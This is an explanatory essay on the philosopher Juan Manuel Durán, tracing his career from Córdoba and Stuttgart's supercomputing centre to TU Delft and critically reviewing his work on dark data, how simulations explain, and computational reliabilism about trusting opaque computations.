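# Juan Manuel Durán: from the philosophy of computer simulation to AI at TU Delft

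## Education, posts and the move to Delft

Juan Manuel Durán is a philosopher of science and technology who trained in Argentina and Germany and works at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Most of his writing concerns computer simulations, which are programs that people run to learn about a system, such as a climate or a satellite's orbit, by imitating its behaviour. Researchers have offered stricter definitions since the early 1960s, and Durán (2018), in *Computer Simulations in Science and Engineering*, sorts them into two traditions. One treats a simulation as a mathematical model implemented on a computer, while the other emphasises its capacity to represent something. The definition given here is closer to the second.

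Durán's best-known proposal, computational reliabilism, is that people can have epistemic justification for believing the output of a computation they cannot inspect, provided that the process behind it is reliable. For example, a meteorologist could be justified in believing a storm simulation's wind pressures for places without instruments if the process that produced them is reliable. Epistemic justification is what makes a belief well founded, so someone who merely guesses the pressure correctly has a true belief without justification. The proposal began with simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to algorithms across the sciences, mainly machine learning.

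### Córdoba, Stuttgart and Córdoba again

Durán studied computer science and philosophy at the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina. While studying, he also worked at the country's National Space Activities Commission. According to *Dr. Juan Durán*, a TU Delft staff biography, the projects involved software engineering, programming neural networks, parallel processing and remote sensing (studying the Earth from a distance, typically by satellite). So he came to the philosophy of simulation with some experience of building scientific software. In his 2018 book, Durán names Marisa Velasco, Pío García and Paul Humphreys as strong presences in his philosophical education. Humphreys gave the field the term "epistemic opacity". A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether to believe its result.

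Durán took his doctorate at the University of Stuttgart, where he joined SimTech, the university's research cluster for simulation science. Much of SimTech's work is technical, such as a project from 2014 to 2017 that developed error-controlled tools and simulation frameworks for future hardware. Ulrike Pompe-Alama, a junior professor, supervised his thesis. The university accepted it on 14 August 2013 and published it in 2014, which is why citations give both years. *Explaining simulated phenomena* (Durán, 2014) defends simulations on the ground that they explain what they simulate.

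Durán then returned to Córdoba as a postdoctoral researcher, funded by CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and began the 2018 book there. *Eric Winsberg y la epistemología de las simulaciones computacionales* (2017), an article from this period, discusses the American philosopher Eric Winsberg, who thinks that simulations need their own epistemology. Winsberg gives three reasons. Justification has to run downwards, from a general theory to a particular application, through steps that the theory guides but does not dictate. It has to be autonomous, because people often use simulations where they lack data to compare the results with. It is also motley, because the credibility of a result rests partly on theory, but also on skills from past work, techniques that worked in other simulations and the advice of colleagues.

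Durán agreed that the standard philosophy of science does not suffice for simulations, but thought it at least premature to demand a new epistemology. He seems to have kept the motley list in mind. In the 2025 chapter, the grounds for calling an algorithm reliable are similarly varied and include formal methods, numerical metrics, the competence of experts and the research culture they work in.

Dating the next two moves takes some inference, because the short biographies give the order of the posts and no years. The journal received the Winsberg article in January 2017 and accepted it in February, and the article carries a Córdoba and CONICET address. In June 2018 Durán signed the preface to the book in Stuttgart, and the acknowledgements mention a shared office there in the present tense. The copyright page of the same book gives a Delft address, and Durán was at Delft by October 2018.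 On this evidence the Stuttgart post began after early 2017 and the move to Delft falls between June and October 2018. Those are bounds. Printed addresses can lag behind a move or run ahead of it, and they do not show when a contract began. (The staff biography is no help here: it dates the 2018 book to 2014.)

### Philosophers in a supercomputing centre

The Stuttgart post was at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS). According to its 2018 annual report, HLRS began in 1996 as the first national supercomputing centre in Germany, and it serves universities and industry. In 2017 its users included cosmologists who ran a galaxy-formation simulation on 24,000 processor cores, and climate scientists who modelled the years 1958 to 2100 and generated two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data.

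Michael Resch, the centre's director, and Andreas Kaminski created a philosophy department at HLRS with funding from Baden-Württemberg's science ministry. Philosophers of science usually work outside such centres and learn about simulations from publications or visits. At HLRS they teach and write research proposals and papers with simulation scientists, so they can follow each step of the method in detail as it happens. Most philosophy of simulation is philosophy of science, but the department also gives more room than usual to the philosophy of technology.

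According to the acknowledgements in Durán's book, the visualisation staff explained their work to him, his office mates checked his formulas, and the department argued over lunch and a new espresso machine. One office mate, Nico Formanek, co-wrote a 2018 paper with him about trust in simulations and now heads the department. It has a new name and, according to HLRS's *Philosophy of Computational Sciences*, studies machine learning as well as simulation.

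### Dark data

Another colleague, Björn Schembera, was a computer scientist writing a doctorate at HLRS while working in the department that oversees its data management. Durán thanks him in the book as a philosopher in disguise. Together they wrote *Dark Data as the New Challenge for Big Data Science* (Schembera and Durán 2019), which appeared online in 2019 and in the March 2020 issue of *Philosophy & Technology*. The paper depends on the centre's own storage records, so it would have been hard to write from a philosophy faculty.

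Dark data, in their sense, is data that is available on a server but unknown to the people who might use it. The main cause is poor metadata, the labels that record who made a file, when, and what it contains. For example, when a researcher who named files by a private system takes a job elsewhere, nobody who remains can tell what the files contain.

Bryan Heidorn had already used the term "dark data" for the data of small, badly funded projects, the sort that ends up on an ageing disk in a desk drawer, and Thomas Goetz had used it for results that are never published. Schembera and Durán object that neither description fits a supercomputing centre, where a small number of projects worth millions of euros produce most of the data and the storage media are in good order. They blame careless researchers less than the facility that leaves researchers to curate their own data, when academic life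 gives them little reason to spend time on it.

To show the size of the problem, they counted the accounts in the HLRS tape archive, which held 19.6 petabytes for 262 accounts on 1 December 2017.

| Account holders | Accounts | Share of accounts | Data (petabytes) | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-registered users | 57 | 22% | 0.62 | 3.16% |
| Inactive users | 72 | 27.5% | 0.049 | 0.25% |
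| Both | 129 | 49.2% | 0.669 | 3.41% |

"Inactive" here means no access for five years, roughly the working life of a supercomputer. Schembera and Durán would also count users as inactive if they transferred less than 100 megabytes over those five years, because someone who logs in only to list files is not really using them.

The share of the data, 3.41%, is probably a better guide than the more alarming share of accounts, which is almost half. HLRS opens an account for every member of a user group, even a group of one, and the paper gives this as the main reason for so many idle accounts. The count also depends on the state of the account, although dark data is defined by bad labelling. It therefore includes well-labelled files whose owners have left and omits badly labelled files whose owners still log in, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Schembera and Durán call the total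 "potential" dark data, which seems right.

Still, 669 terabytes is about a third of what the climate project generated, and HLRS keeps two copies of everything at two sites. They argue that the larger cost is what has already been spent on training the researchers and producing the data. The public pays for most of that at a university centre.

Their remedy is a new job, the scientific data officer. This person would

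- label data with standard metadata, or help researchers to do so;
- look after the centre's data management systems, if it runs its own;
- train the staff and pass knowledge between projects;
- check the archive regularly for files that are going dark;
- take charge of data whose owners have left.

Schembera and Durán use an example to argue that a script could not simply replace the data officer. A user does nothing for most of five years and then, just before the deadline, copies all the files into another folder. A script would restart the five-year period and the centre would store everything twice, but a person could notice the pattern and ask what the user wants. Schembera and Durán also distinguish the job from existing ones. A system administrator keeps the machines running, a chief data officer serves the aims of a business, and a security officer guards the systems, while the data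 officer works to ensure that other researchers can find and reuse what the centre holds.

The job carries a lot of power, and much of the paper is about how an officer might abuse it, for example by labelling one group's data faster than another's, putting favoured projects on safer storage, or deleting files without anyone checking. Worse, by writing false metadata the officer could change which results turn up in a later statistical study, which would amount to falsifying data without producing any. Schembera and Durán want committees with a say over deletion, audits of the officer's decisions, a way for researchers to complain, and a professional code of conduct that the engineer Tuncer Ören and collaborators had written for people who build simulations. These checks are sensible, though they make putting one person in charge less appealing. The statistics establish that there is a problem,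 but Schembera and Durán have only arguments for this particular solution.

HLRS did act on part of it. The centre checked its data inventory, identified dark data and began discussing new procedures. Schembera then designed a metadata standard for computational engineering, with software that extracts some of the labels automatically. According to HLRS's *Shining Light on Dark Data*, the software would still need a researcher or data officer to pick out the keywords that matter in each discipline.

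The paper also touches on Durán's main subject. One task of the data officer would be to retrieve old results when someone wants to reproduce a simulation, or to find out whether similar simulations have succeeded or failed. That track record can support trust in a new result, but only if people can still find it.

### Delft

At Delft, Durán joined the ethics and philosophy of technology section in the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, a large group for its field. TU Delft's online staff list from November 2025 shows five full professors, six associate professors, fifteen assistant professors (including Durán) and about twenty doctoral candidates. In August 2026, *Juan Manuel Durán*, an undated profile from 4TU.Ethics, the ethics network of the Dutch technical universities, still listed him as an assistant professor. The programme for the University of Luxembourg's *5th Luxembourg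 Workshop on AI & Epistemology* lists him as a Delft philosopher speaking in July 2026 on whether algorithms can take part in scientific knowledge.

The section's interests are more practical than those of most philosophy departments. Pesch (2021), in *Newsletter*, describes its work as ethical reflection on problems such as the COVID-19 crisis, global warming, artificial intelligence and fake news. According to his staff biography, Durán lectures on research design and on creative and critical thinking, and tutors in courses on engineering ethics, information technology and values, the philosophy of science, and critical reflection on technology. He also belongs to the core research team of the university's Digital Ethics Centre, where TU Delft lists his themes as computer-based research and explainable and trustworthy AI. In September 2025 he helped to organise a workshop at Delft on the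 ethics and epistemology of AI. 4TU announced Karin Jongsma, with whom he has written on medical AI, as one of the keynote speakers.

In 2019 Durán received the Herbert A. Simon Award from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). TU Delft's *Juan Durán wins prestigious Herbert Simon award* attributes the award to his work on the philosophy of computer simulations, particularly scientific explanation. The award is for early-career scholars. IACAP's *Call for Nominations* sets the limit at roughly ten years after the doctorate and asks for people "likely to reshape debates" where computing and philosophy meet. The 2025 winner, Emily Sullivan, works on understanding and explanation in machine learning and previously held a postdoctoral post in philosophy and ethics of technology at Delft.

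Durán's turn towards AI shows in a fellowship at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), as part of a theme group that NIAS runs with the Lorentz Center, a workshop centre in Leiden. NIAS's profile *Juan M. Durán* gives no dates, but it lists publications up to 2018, so it is no older than that. The project was about accountability in medical AI, including what people know once they have explained a system's result, and what follows ethically from having that explanation, for bias and discrimination as well as for accountability. According to the project description, the ability to explain these results is essential to a morally admissible medical practice. This gives explanation a stronger role than readers of the later work might expect, since under computational reliabilism a doctor can have good grounds for believing a system's output without seeing how the system produced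 it. The two positions are compatible if explaining a result is separate from having justification for believing it.

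## Doctoral thesis and book: how a computer simulation explains

Durán's early work joined a debate about whether a simulation counts as an experiment, given that it uses no physical sample of its subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), the conventional view was that simulations are inferior to experiments because they lack "materiality" and deal only in abstractions. Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that simulations are material too, because they run on a physical computer, and that this puts them on a par with conventional experiments.

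Researchers can measure a bone's strength in the laboratory by pressing on it with a machine until it breaks. This destroys the sample and does not separate the strength of the material from the strength of the structure. *The Non-theory-driven Character of Computer Simulations and Their Role as Exploratory Strategies* (Durán, 2023) describes two simulations that researchers at Berkeley used instead. For one, they cut a cow's hipbone into very thin slices, turned each slice into a digital image and reassembled the images into a three-dimensional bone. For the other, they built a stylised bone from a grid, using average measurements of real ones. Mary Morgan, who has written about these bones, thinks that a simulation can surprise researchers but not confound them, because they know what they put into the model and can trace an odd result back to it. An experiment can confound them because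 it follows causes in the world, which a simulation only represents.

In 2013 Durán and Eckhart Arnold edited a volume on the debate, *Computer Simulations and the Changing Face of Scientific Experimentation*. Durán's own chapter is about the "materiality argument", and he later cited it for an objection to views like Parker's. The objection is that many different physical processes can carry out the same computation, so any likeness between events in the chips and events in the bone is thin and contrived. This seems right, because researchers would learn much the same thing about the bone if they ran the program on a different machine.

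In the thesis, Durán complained that philosophers had spent too much effort comparing simulations with laboratory experiments. He defended simulations by arguing that they explain, and so give people understanding. He could argue this without first deciding whether simulations are experiments.

### What does the explaining

Durán's *Varying the explanatory span* (2017) starts from two earlier accounts of how simulations explain. Paul Weirich thought that a simulated market explains an efficient allocation of goods only if the economic model behind it does. Ulrich Krohs (2008) reached a similar conclusion. He argued that programmers have to alter a theoretical model before a computer can run it, and that nobody expects to find the altered mechanism in the world. On his view, the simulation does not itself explain the real process, and any explanation takes "a detour via the theoretical model".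 For both philosophers, a mathematical model explains something in the world and the computer only does the calculations.

Durán changes both sides of this relation. In the first instance, the simulation model explains the simulation's results. The simulation model here is the model as programmed, with its loops, subroutines and approximations.

Durán starts with the results for two reasons. First, researchers often have no other access to the system, as with the evolution of life on Earth, and some simulations have no counterpart in the world, such as one that sets the gravitational constant to an impossible value. Second, some of what appears in the results may come from the computation, so someone who explains the world directly from the output could mistake a numerical error for a fact about nature.

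### The satellite

The article's example is a program by M. M. Woolfson and G. J. Pert that simulates a satellite orbiting a planet. The planet has about the mass of Jupiter, and the satellite has about the mass of Triton, Neptune's largest moon. The satellite consists of three equal masses joined in a triangle by springs, so the planet's gravity can stretch it. The satellite starts 100,000 kilometres away with an orbital eccentricity of 0.6 (a circle's is 0). The program simulates 125,000 seconds of its motion, roughly 15 orbits on these values.

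A graph of the eccentricity over time has a spike at each closest approach and a steady downward trend. The planet stretches the satellite, but the bulge lags behind the line between the two bodies as the satellite approaches and runs ahead of it as the satellite recedes. This misalignment passes angular momentum from the orbit to the satellite's spin and back again, which produces the spikes.

To turn this into a theory of explanation, Durán uses Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, on which to explain is to derive descriptions of many phenomena from as few and as strict patterns of argument as possible. He gives two reasons for the choice. On Kitcher's account explanation depends on what scientists already accept, and they build simulations from accepted science. One simulation can also produce many results when researchers change its parameters. A pattern of argument has three parts,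 to which Kitcher adds comments, and Durán fills them in as follows:

- Schematic sentences are statements with blanks. Here they describe two bodies of unequal mass, the three-part satellite, and the subroutines that calculate accelerations and move the bodies forward in time.
- Filling instructions tell the reader what to put in the blanks, such as the masses, the gravitational constant and the starting positions.
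- The classification identifies the premises and what follows from them.
- The comments hold what the other parts cannot, including the size of the numerical errors.

The pattern's conclusion is that the spikes come from the exchange of angular momentum. With other fillings, the same pattern could apply to electric charges instead of masses.

Kitcher had used comments for minor details and corrections. Durán also uses them for numerical errors that build up over thousands of steps, because these are often too hard to measure and derive. He admits that this is not ideal. Researchers know about an error that appears only in the comments, but they have not strictly explained it if explaining means deriving. The derivation of the spikes is also less complete than it looks, since its conclusion already contains the physical explanation and the listed equations do not show how to reach that conclusion.

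The downward trend is supposed to be the decisive case. Durán attributes it to rounding errors in the program, and argues that the mathematical model cannot account for it. Anyone who relied on that model might wrongly conclude that the real satellite's orbit will become circular. But the physics of the example predicts exactly this. The orbit's energy *E* and angular momentum *H* are

$$E = -\frac{GMm}{2a}, \qquad H = m\sqrt{GMa(1-e^2)}$$

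where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *m* are the masses of the planet and the satellite, *a* is half the long axis of the orbit and *e* is the eccentricity. (The article and the 2018 book both print the second formula without its square root, which the units require.) The satellite is not perfectly elastic, so the stretching turns some of its energy into heat. As *E* falls, *a* must shrink. If *H* stays constant, so does *a*(1 − *e*²), and therefore *e* must fall too. The passage from Woolfson and Pert that Durán reproduces in the 2018 book gives this reasoning and concludes that the orbit must round off.

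So the decline is probably, at least in large part, a real effect of tidal friction. Rounding may add to it, and in one place the article claims only that errors are "partly responsible". Durán reports no run that would separate the two causes, such as one with the friction switched off or the time step shortened.

Durán's general point still holds, because numerical artefacts do exist and the original equations alone will not explain them. But the example supports Krohs more than Durán, because we used the mathematical model to decide which part of the graph to take seriously. The boundary between the mathematical model and the simulation model is also blurry, because Durán treats the three masses as an addition of the simulation model but lists the equations for their springs with the mathematical model.

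### From the results to the world

Krohs wanted to explain real processes, and Durán agrees that this is usually why people run simulations. On his account, researchers first fit the results into the simulation model, and then into the wider body of science behind it, here Newtonian mechanics. They can then apply this understanding to a real satellite, but only for the results that represent one, which he thinks include the spikes but not the trend.

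For Durán, explanations bring a practical gain as well as the understanding that Kitcher promised. Someone who knows why a result contains an error can correct the program, so explanations help researchers to build better simulations. He also suggests that they could build the satellite, but an object of 3 × 10²² kilograms is too massive to build.

The account still needs a way to tell which results represent the world. Explaining a result shows how the program produced it, but a program can produce a false result in an intelligible way. Durán mentions verification, which checks that a program computes its model correctly, and validation, which checks that the model fits the world well enough for its purpose. Both have to be done separately from the explanation.

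With that added, much of the dispute with Krohs seems to be over which question to ask. Krohs asks what explains the planet and satellite, while Durán asks what explains the graph. A careful researcher would want both answers. Durán's question is better when a program goes wrong or simulates something that could not exist. In such cases Krohs has to treat the program as simulating a fictitious system, whereas Durán can explain the results in their own right.

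### The 2018 book and two views of simulation

*Computer Simulations in Science and Engineering* places this argument in a broad introduction to simulation for scientists, engineers, policy makers and the public. Durán covers definitions of simulation, the parts of a simulation model, how simulations compare with experiments, trust in simulations, and their uses (explanation, prediction, exploration and visualisation). The last two chapters compare simulations with big data and survey the ethics of simulation. He leaves out the social sciences and policy making, saying he is not a specialist in them.

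In the book, Durán also answers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who argued in 2009 that simulations are new to science but raise few new philosophical questions. He shares some of their doubts, and does not think that a new method could force philosophers to rewrite their subject. He thinks it is enough that simulations unsettle existing ideas, such as the idea that an explanation always explains something in the world.

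People in the two traditions that Durán found in the definitions value simulations for different reasons and respond differently to poor results. Some see simulation as a way of solving equations. They take the program to be the mathematical model, with nothing relevant added, and use it because they couldn't solve the equations with pen and paper. Daniel Teichroew and John Lubin called it "a technique of last resort" in 1966. If the results are poor, the natural remedy is a faster machine or more memory. Others see simulation as a description of a system's behaviour and value a program for how well it represents the system. G. Birtwistle wrote in 1979 that experimenting on a good model could spare people disasters. When researchers who hold this view get poor results, they return to the design and ask whether they described the system properly or chose the right programming language.

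In *A Formal Framework for Computer Simulations*, Durán (2019) uses the two views to sort current disputes. Someone who thinks that a program merely solves a model will expect the model to explain, as Krohs and Weirich do. The sorting is imperfect, since some writers have held both views in the same work. Durán does not say that either view is simply wrong, but his theory of explanation depends on the view of simulation as description.

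### Simulation models as a kind of their own

In *What is a Simulation Model?*, Durán (2020) tries to show in detail what a program contains besides equations. Large simulations usually combine many mathematical models. Programmers code each model as what Durán calls a kernel simulation, and add integration modules that connect the kernels, synchronize them and bring in outside data. He calls the whole process "recasting".

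One of his examples is GLEaM, a simulation of how epidemics spread around the world. It has one layer for population and mobility, another for the travel links between local populations, and a third for the disease within each population. It also draws on census data and an airline industry database of airports with direct flights. The list of airports is not part of any of the mathematical models, but the simulation depends on it. The models started out separate and may need to be adapted to fit together, unlike the pieces of a large model that has been split up to make it manageable.

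Durán concludes that how a whole simulation represents its subject is a separate question from how each part does. He admits that he offers no theory of how the whole does so. He makes an exception for programs that implement a single mathematical model, where the two questions coincide. This is awkward, since his main example of explanation is still the satellite simulation, which comes close to being such a program. He now blames its downward trend on truncation, the error from moving in finite steps, rather than rounding. The epidemic simulations would make a better test, but reconstructing every function in one of them as a pattern of argument would be very hard, and he leaves open how much detail an explanation needs.

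Durán thinks computer science and software engineering are the best guides to simulation models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, groups the 2020 paper with work that still borrows almost exclusively from the philosophy of models. Durán is fairly cautious in his 2024 handbook chapter, *Computer simulations*, where he describes the view that simulation models are distant from mathematical ones as "exploratory".

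### Exploring without a theory in the lead

In the 2023 paper, Durán ties simulations even less closely to mathematics. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle had distinguished experiments that test a theory's predictions from exploratory ones, in which researchers look for regularities before they have a settled theory, as in the early work on static electricity. Durán argues that some simulations are exploratory in this sense. They are not "theory-driven", because researchers can neither predict the results from a mathematical model nor trace them back to one afterwards.

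His main case is a system for detecting an airborne anthrax attack. Its network has millions of nodes that represent people, with details such as age, gender and state of infection (none, 24 hours, 48 hours or 72 hours). The program updates the probability of an outbreak as data come in and raises an alert when the probability passes a set threshold. The probabilities are mathematical, but Durán points out that programmers write many of the rules for how the infection spreads directly in code, as nested if-then conditions.

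This shows less than he wants. He grants in a footnote that mathematics could in principle represent such a system, so the advantage of code is convenience. A program without a prior mathematical model can also still contain plenty of theory, such as the assumption that infection has those four states.

The uses of exploration he describes are more persuasive. In a simulation, researchers can vary far more parameters than they could in a laboratory, for example to find materials worth testing under extreme heat and pressure. They can also try situations that have not happened. The anthrax team mixed invented patients into real emergency department records from a period with no known outbreak, and measured how quickly and accurately the system detected the simulated outbreak.

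Simulations can also start new lines of research. Durán cites a comparison of GLEaM with a simulation that represents individual Italians and their households, schools and workplaces. When each case initially infects an average of 1.5 others, the epidemic reaches 36% of people in GLEaM and 26% in the other simulation. When each case infects 2.3, it reaches 56% and 49%. Durán calls this a good match, which is generous at the lower rate. Two simulations can also agree and both be wrong, and he accepts that there weren't enough data to validate these two. They are still useful for finding research questions, such as which parts of the travel network are most vulnerable.

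### Simulations as a singularity

Paul Humphreys had argued that science now relies on computers as authorities superior to people for some kinds of knowledge. In a 2017 chapter on the technological singularity, Durán asked whether simulations amount to a singularity in the empirical sciences. He uses the term for a situation in which computers both enhance people's cognitive abilities and displace people from the centre of producing knowledge. An ordinary weather simulation could meet both conditions, because neither requires the superhuman machine intelligence that the term usually suggests, or any intelligence in the simulation.

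He finds the enhancement relatively easy to accept. Displacement is harder to accept because it requires simulations to be reliable (to give valid results most of the time) without people having to vouch for them. He therefore bases their reliability on verification and validation and tries to keep human agents out of the analysis. That is difficult because people choose the tests and decide how close the fit must be. Keeping people out would also rule out the appeal to experts' competence that Durán makes in the 2025 chapter.

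## The 2018 paper with Nico Formanek on trusting simulations

In 2018, a year after the chapter on the singularity, Durán published a paper with Nico Formanek, the office mate from HLRS. The paper included human experts among the grounds for trusting a simulation.

According to Leuphana's university profile *Niko Formanek*, Formanek took bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at TU Darmstadt. In 2016 he began a doctorate at HLRS on how simulation changes physics, with Andreas Kaminski and the philosopher Claus Beisbart as advisers. His case study was quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together. In the 1970s physicists developed a lattice version of the theory so that computers could simulate it, and Formanek argues that this version is a new type of physical theory. He now heads HLRS's philosophy department and works on trust in computer-intensive methods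 and the trustworthiness of AI, according to HLRS's *Nico Formanek*.

### Steps that nobody can check

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) starts from a puzzle about mathematics. Mathematicians know that every composite number has a prime factorisation, even though nobody can examine every natural number. They prove such results by methods like induction, but a sceptic can ask what makes those methods valid. Simulations raise a similar worry because they take far more steps than a person could follow.

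Humphreys's definition of opacity concerns what a person *X* knows, at a time *t*, about the epistemically relevant elements of a process. Durán and Formanek treat the process as a justification, meaning an argument (not necessarily deductive) from premises to a conclusion, and the relevant elements as the steps of that argument. They also replace "know" with two abilities. *X* must be able to access the steps, which fails if the machine generates and discards them too fast for *X* to follow. *X* must also be able to survey them, as mathematicians survey a proof, which requires that the argument is finite and that *X* can check it in a finite time.

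Durán and Formanek call a process opaque to someone who lacks access to its steps *and* cannot survey them. "Or" would fit better than "and", because they also point out that someone with full access would probably still be unable to check every step, and such a process should surely count as opaque.

Opacity depends on the person. Suppose someone who knows how a processor's circuits work writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world". The run is not opaque to this person, who can justify every step and can treat familiar parts, such as the circuit that adds two binary digits, as already justified. The same knowledge would not be enough for a large program, because going through the justification would take too long.

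Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. Checking a billion billion steps is logically possible, but Durán and Formanek use a common-sense reading of "impossible", on which people have finite time, space and mental capacity, and whatever they cannot do within those limits is impossible for them. On this reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to everyone. If justification required checking each step, nobody would be justified in believing the results.

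Julian Newman argued in 2015 that opacity is a symptom of bad practice. He thought that modellers who adopted sound software engineering would build programs from modules in which they could find and correct errors, and that such programs are not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details. Programmers who use a module usually see what it does but not how, and the details they can ignore are essential at a lower level. Someone can therefore write excellent code without being able to relate it to the physical events in the processor.

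I would put less weight on this reply than they do, were it not for a second argument they cite.

Programmers hide such details on purpose and could usually look them up. John Symons and Jack Horner make the better argument that nobody could test every path through a large program within a human timescale. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Modules reduce the problem because people can test each one separately, but the modules also have to work together.

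### The espresso machine

Durán and Formanek respond by dropping the demand that anyone check the steps. They borrow Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which they state roughly as follows:

> If a person *S* believes a proposition *p* at time *t* as a result of a process *m*, and *m* is reliable, then *S* is justified in believing *p* at *t*.

A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs, though it can fail. Computational reliabilism keeps the formula but restricts *p* to propositions about the results of a simulation (for example, that they suggest a rise in Arctic temperatures) and *m* to reliable simulations.

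They illustrate this with an espresso machine, an example they credit to Goldman. A bad machine can make one good cup by luck. If a reliable machine made the cup, and you still have the machine tomorrow, the next cup is more likely to be good. For simulations, the claim is that

$$P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid m \text{ reliable}) > P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid m \text{ unreliable but lucky once})$$

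This can be true even if you don't know how the machine works. But the inequality only compares two machines, and the paper gives no figure for how often a simulation must be right to count as reliable.

### Four sources of reliability

Since nobody can establish a simulation's reliability by following the computation, Durán and Formanek look to four other sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

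To verify the code, researchers check that the numerical algorithms are programmed correctly and that the software works on the intended hardware, with its compilers and libraries. They also verify particular runs by looking for mistakes in the input, numerical errors in the solution and mistakes in the analysis of the output. Durán's satellite example lacked this kind of check. In validation, researchers compare the results with measurements, then judge whether the accuracy carries over to the conditions they care about and is good enough there.

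Robustness analysis helps when researchers cannot tell whether a result reflects the system or a quirk of the model. As the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes it, researchers build several models that differ in structure and not just in parameter values, look for a result that all the models share, and then look for the common structure that produces it. Durán and Formanek use the comparison of GLEaM with the simulation of individual Italians, which agree closely on when an epidemic peaks. They conclude that the core structures of the two simulations correspond very well to the actual timing of the epidemic. This conclusion is too strong, because two models are a small sample for a method that works best with many, and these two shared the same starting conditions.

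A history of implementations matters because programmers reuse techniques. Someone simulating a network might build it as a ring in one prototype and as a star in another, and later programmers can draw on the comparison. The idea owes a lot to Winsberg. Durán and Formanek add that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

Durán and Formanek follow Harry Collins and Robert Evans on expert knowledge, who hold that people acquire expertise by joining a group of experts and can lose it by spending time away. A physicist who knows the theory but nothing about the program counts as an expert on the simulation, and so does a programmer who knows little about the theory. Experts approve the assumptions, judge whether models are relevantly similar, and decide what range of results to accept. Deciding the range is risky, because experts who accept only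 what they expected may reject a correct but surprising result.

Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert knowledge because these methods depend on mathematics, while an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They do not try to measure the difference. They also make an exception for climate science, where data are scarce, validation is hard and the justification comes largely from experts. This is a big exception, because the shortage of data that Winsberg stressed is common well beyond climate science. Validation also involves experts' choices, so it partly depends on the expert knowledge ranked below it.

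### Where the chain ends

Process reliabilism has a simple way of stopping demands for further justification. If Peter learns from an algebra textbook that 2 + 2 = 4, and algebra is in fact reliable, he is justified whether or not he can show this. Durán and Formanek find this inadequate for science because it cannot explain why researchers put so much effort into verification, or how to judge the strength of their methods.

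They therefore argue that a researcher can be justified in believing a result because the simulation is reliable, without first justifying the simulation, but that a researcher who thinks a verification procedure is reliable has to give reasons. This second requirement brings back the JJ-principle, that a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. Trust in the results depends on a chain of reliable processes. For example, nobody should trust a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated if the program scatters the households with a faulty random-number generator. In a footnote, Durán and Formanek ask where the chain ends and say that they cannot answer.

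The regress returns if researchers need the reasons before they can be justified in believing a result, because verification relies on mathematics and often on other software, which needs its own verification and may be just as opaque as the simulation. Durán and Formanek sometimes write as if researchers do need the reasons first, for instance when they require that people show the sources to be reliable. But their formal definition requires only that the simulation *be* reliable. On that reading, the reasons matter to people who want to find out whether it is reliable or to convince somebody else. This avoids the regress, but it makes the theory hardly different from Goldman's, and it does not help a researcher who wonders whether a particular simulation is reliable.

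Schmidt and Blatt (2026), both at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combine the two readings in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They describe computational reliabilism as a hybrid, in which the reliable process justifies the belief from outside and a responsible person must also be able to give reasons for calling the process reliable. They think this extra demand makes sense only if the theory aims to guide action.

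This seems the best way to read the 2018 paper, and it makes the regress less alarming. People who have to act can stop checking once further checks would not change what they do. That would not satisfy a determined sceptic. But someone who can defend a handful of checks by tracing them back to mathematics and measurements that other scientists accept is better off than someone facing a billion billion unseen steps. They are in much the same position as anyone who uses a telescope.

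Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises a related problem about how warrant passes from a test to a simulation's results. Even if the test is faultless, there has to be some reason why passing it makes the simulation's next result more likely to be right. Alvarado also thinks that features internal to a system are essential to its reliability, which is a difficulty for a theory that relies on external evidence. Schmidt and Blatt partly agree, because people need some idea of how a system works to know what kinds of error to expect.

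### Rare but gross errors

Humphreys later raised another objection to reliabilism, arguing in a 2020 talk that counting right and wrong answers leaves out how bad the wrong ones are. Suppose a face-recognition program has a long record of identifying the right suspects and then picks out an innocent person. Its success rate barely changes, but Humphreys thought a single error could be bad enough for people to stop calling the program reliable. He called these statistically insignificant but serious errors.

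*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts this as a real challenge and gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The module had worked in Ariane 4, and nobody had adequately checked that it suited the new rocket. In 2018, Durán and Formanek had mentioned this danger of moving a technique with a good record into a new setting.

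Durán's reply explains when people may still call a program reliable after a gross error. They may attribute the error to bad luck if it does not recur when they run the program again under similar conditions, but if it does, the fault is probably systematic. This is sensible, but people can learn little from two runs about a fault that appears once in a thousand. On a supercomputer, even repeating a run can be difficult. Formanek's current project at HLRS concerns simulations that run in parallel and so may not give bit-for-bit identical results.

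Other errors come from a change in conditions, as when a face-recognition program built for uncovered faces is used on people in surgical masks. Durán advises people to suspend their confidence until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the program. If the grounds for calling it reliable were wrong from the start, people must give those grounds up once better ones are available. He puts Ariane 5 in this group, after a reviewer objected that nobody can simply rerun a rocket launch. He says formal verification would have found the fault, so better grounds could have been obtained. But his condition applies only once people have better grounds, and doesn't require them to look for any before the launch.

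Durán also wants to prevent an endless series of replacements, so he requires that no better grounds replace the new ones. The old regress returns, since nobody can show in advance that nothing better will turn up.

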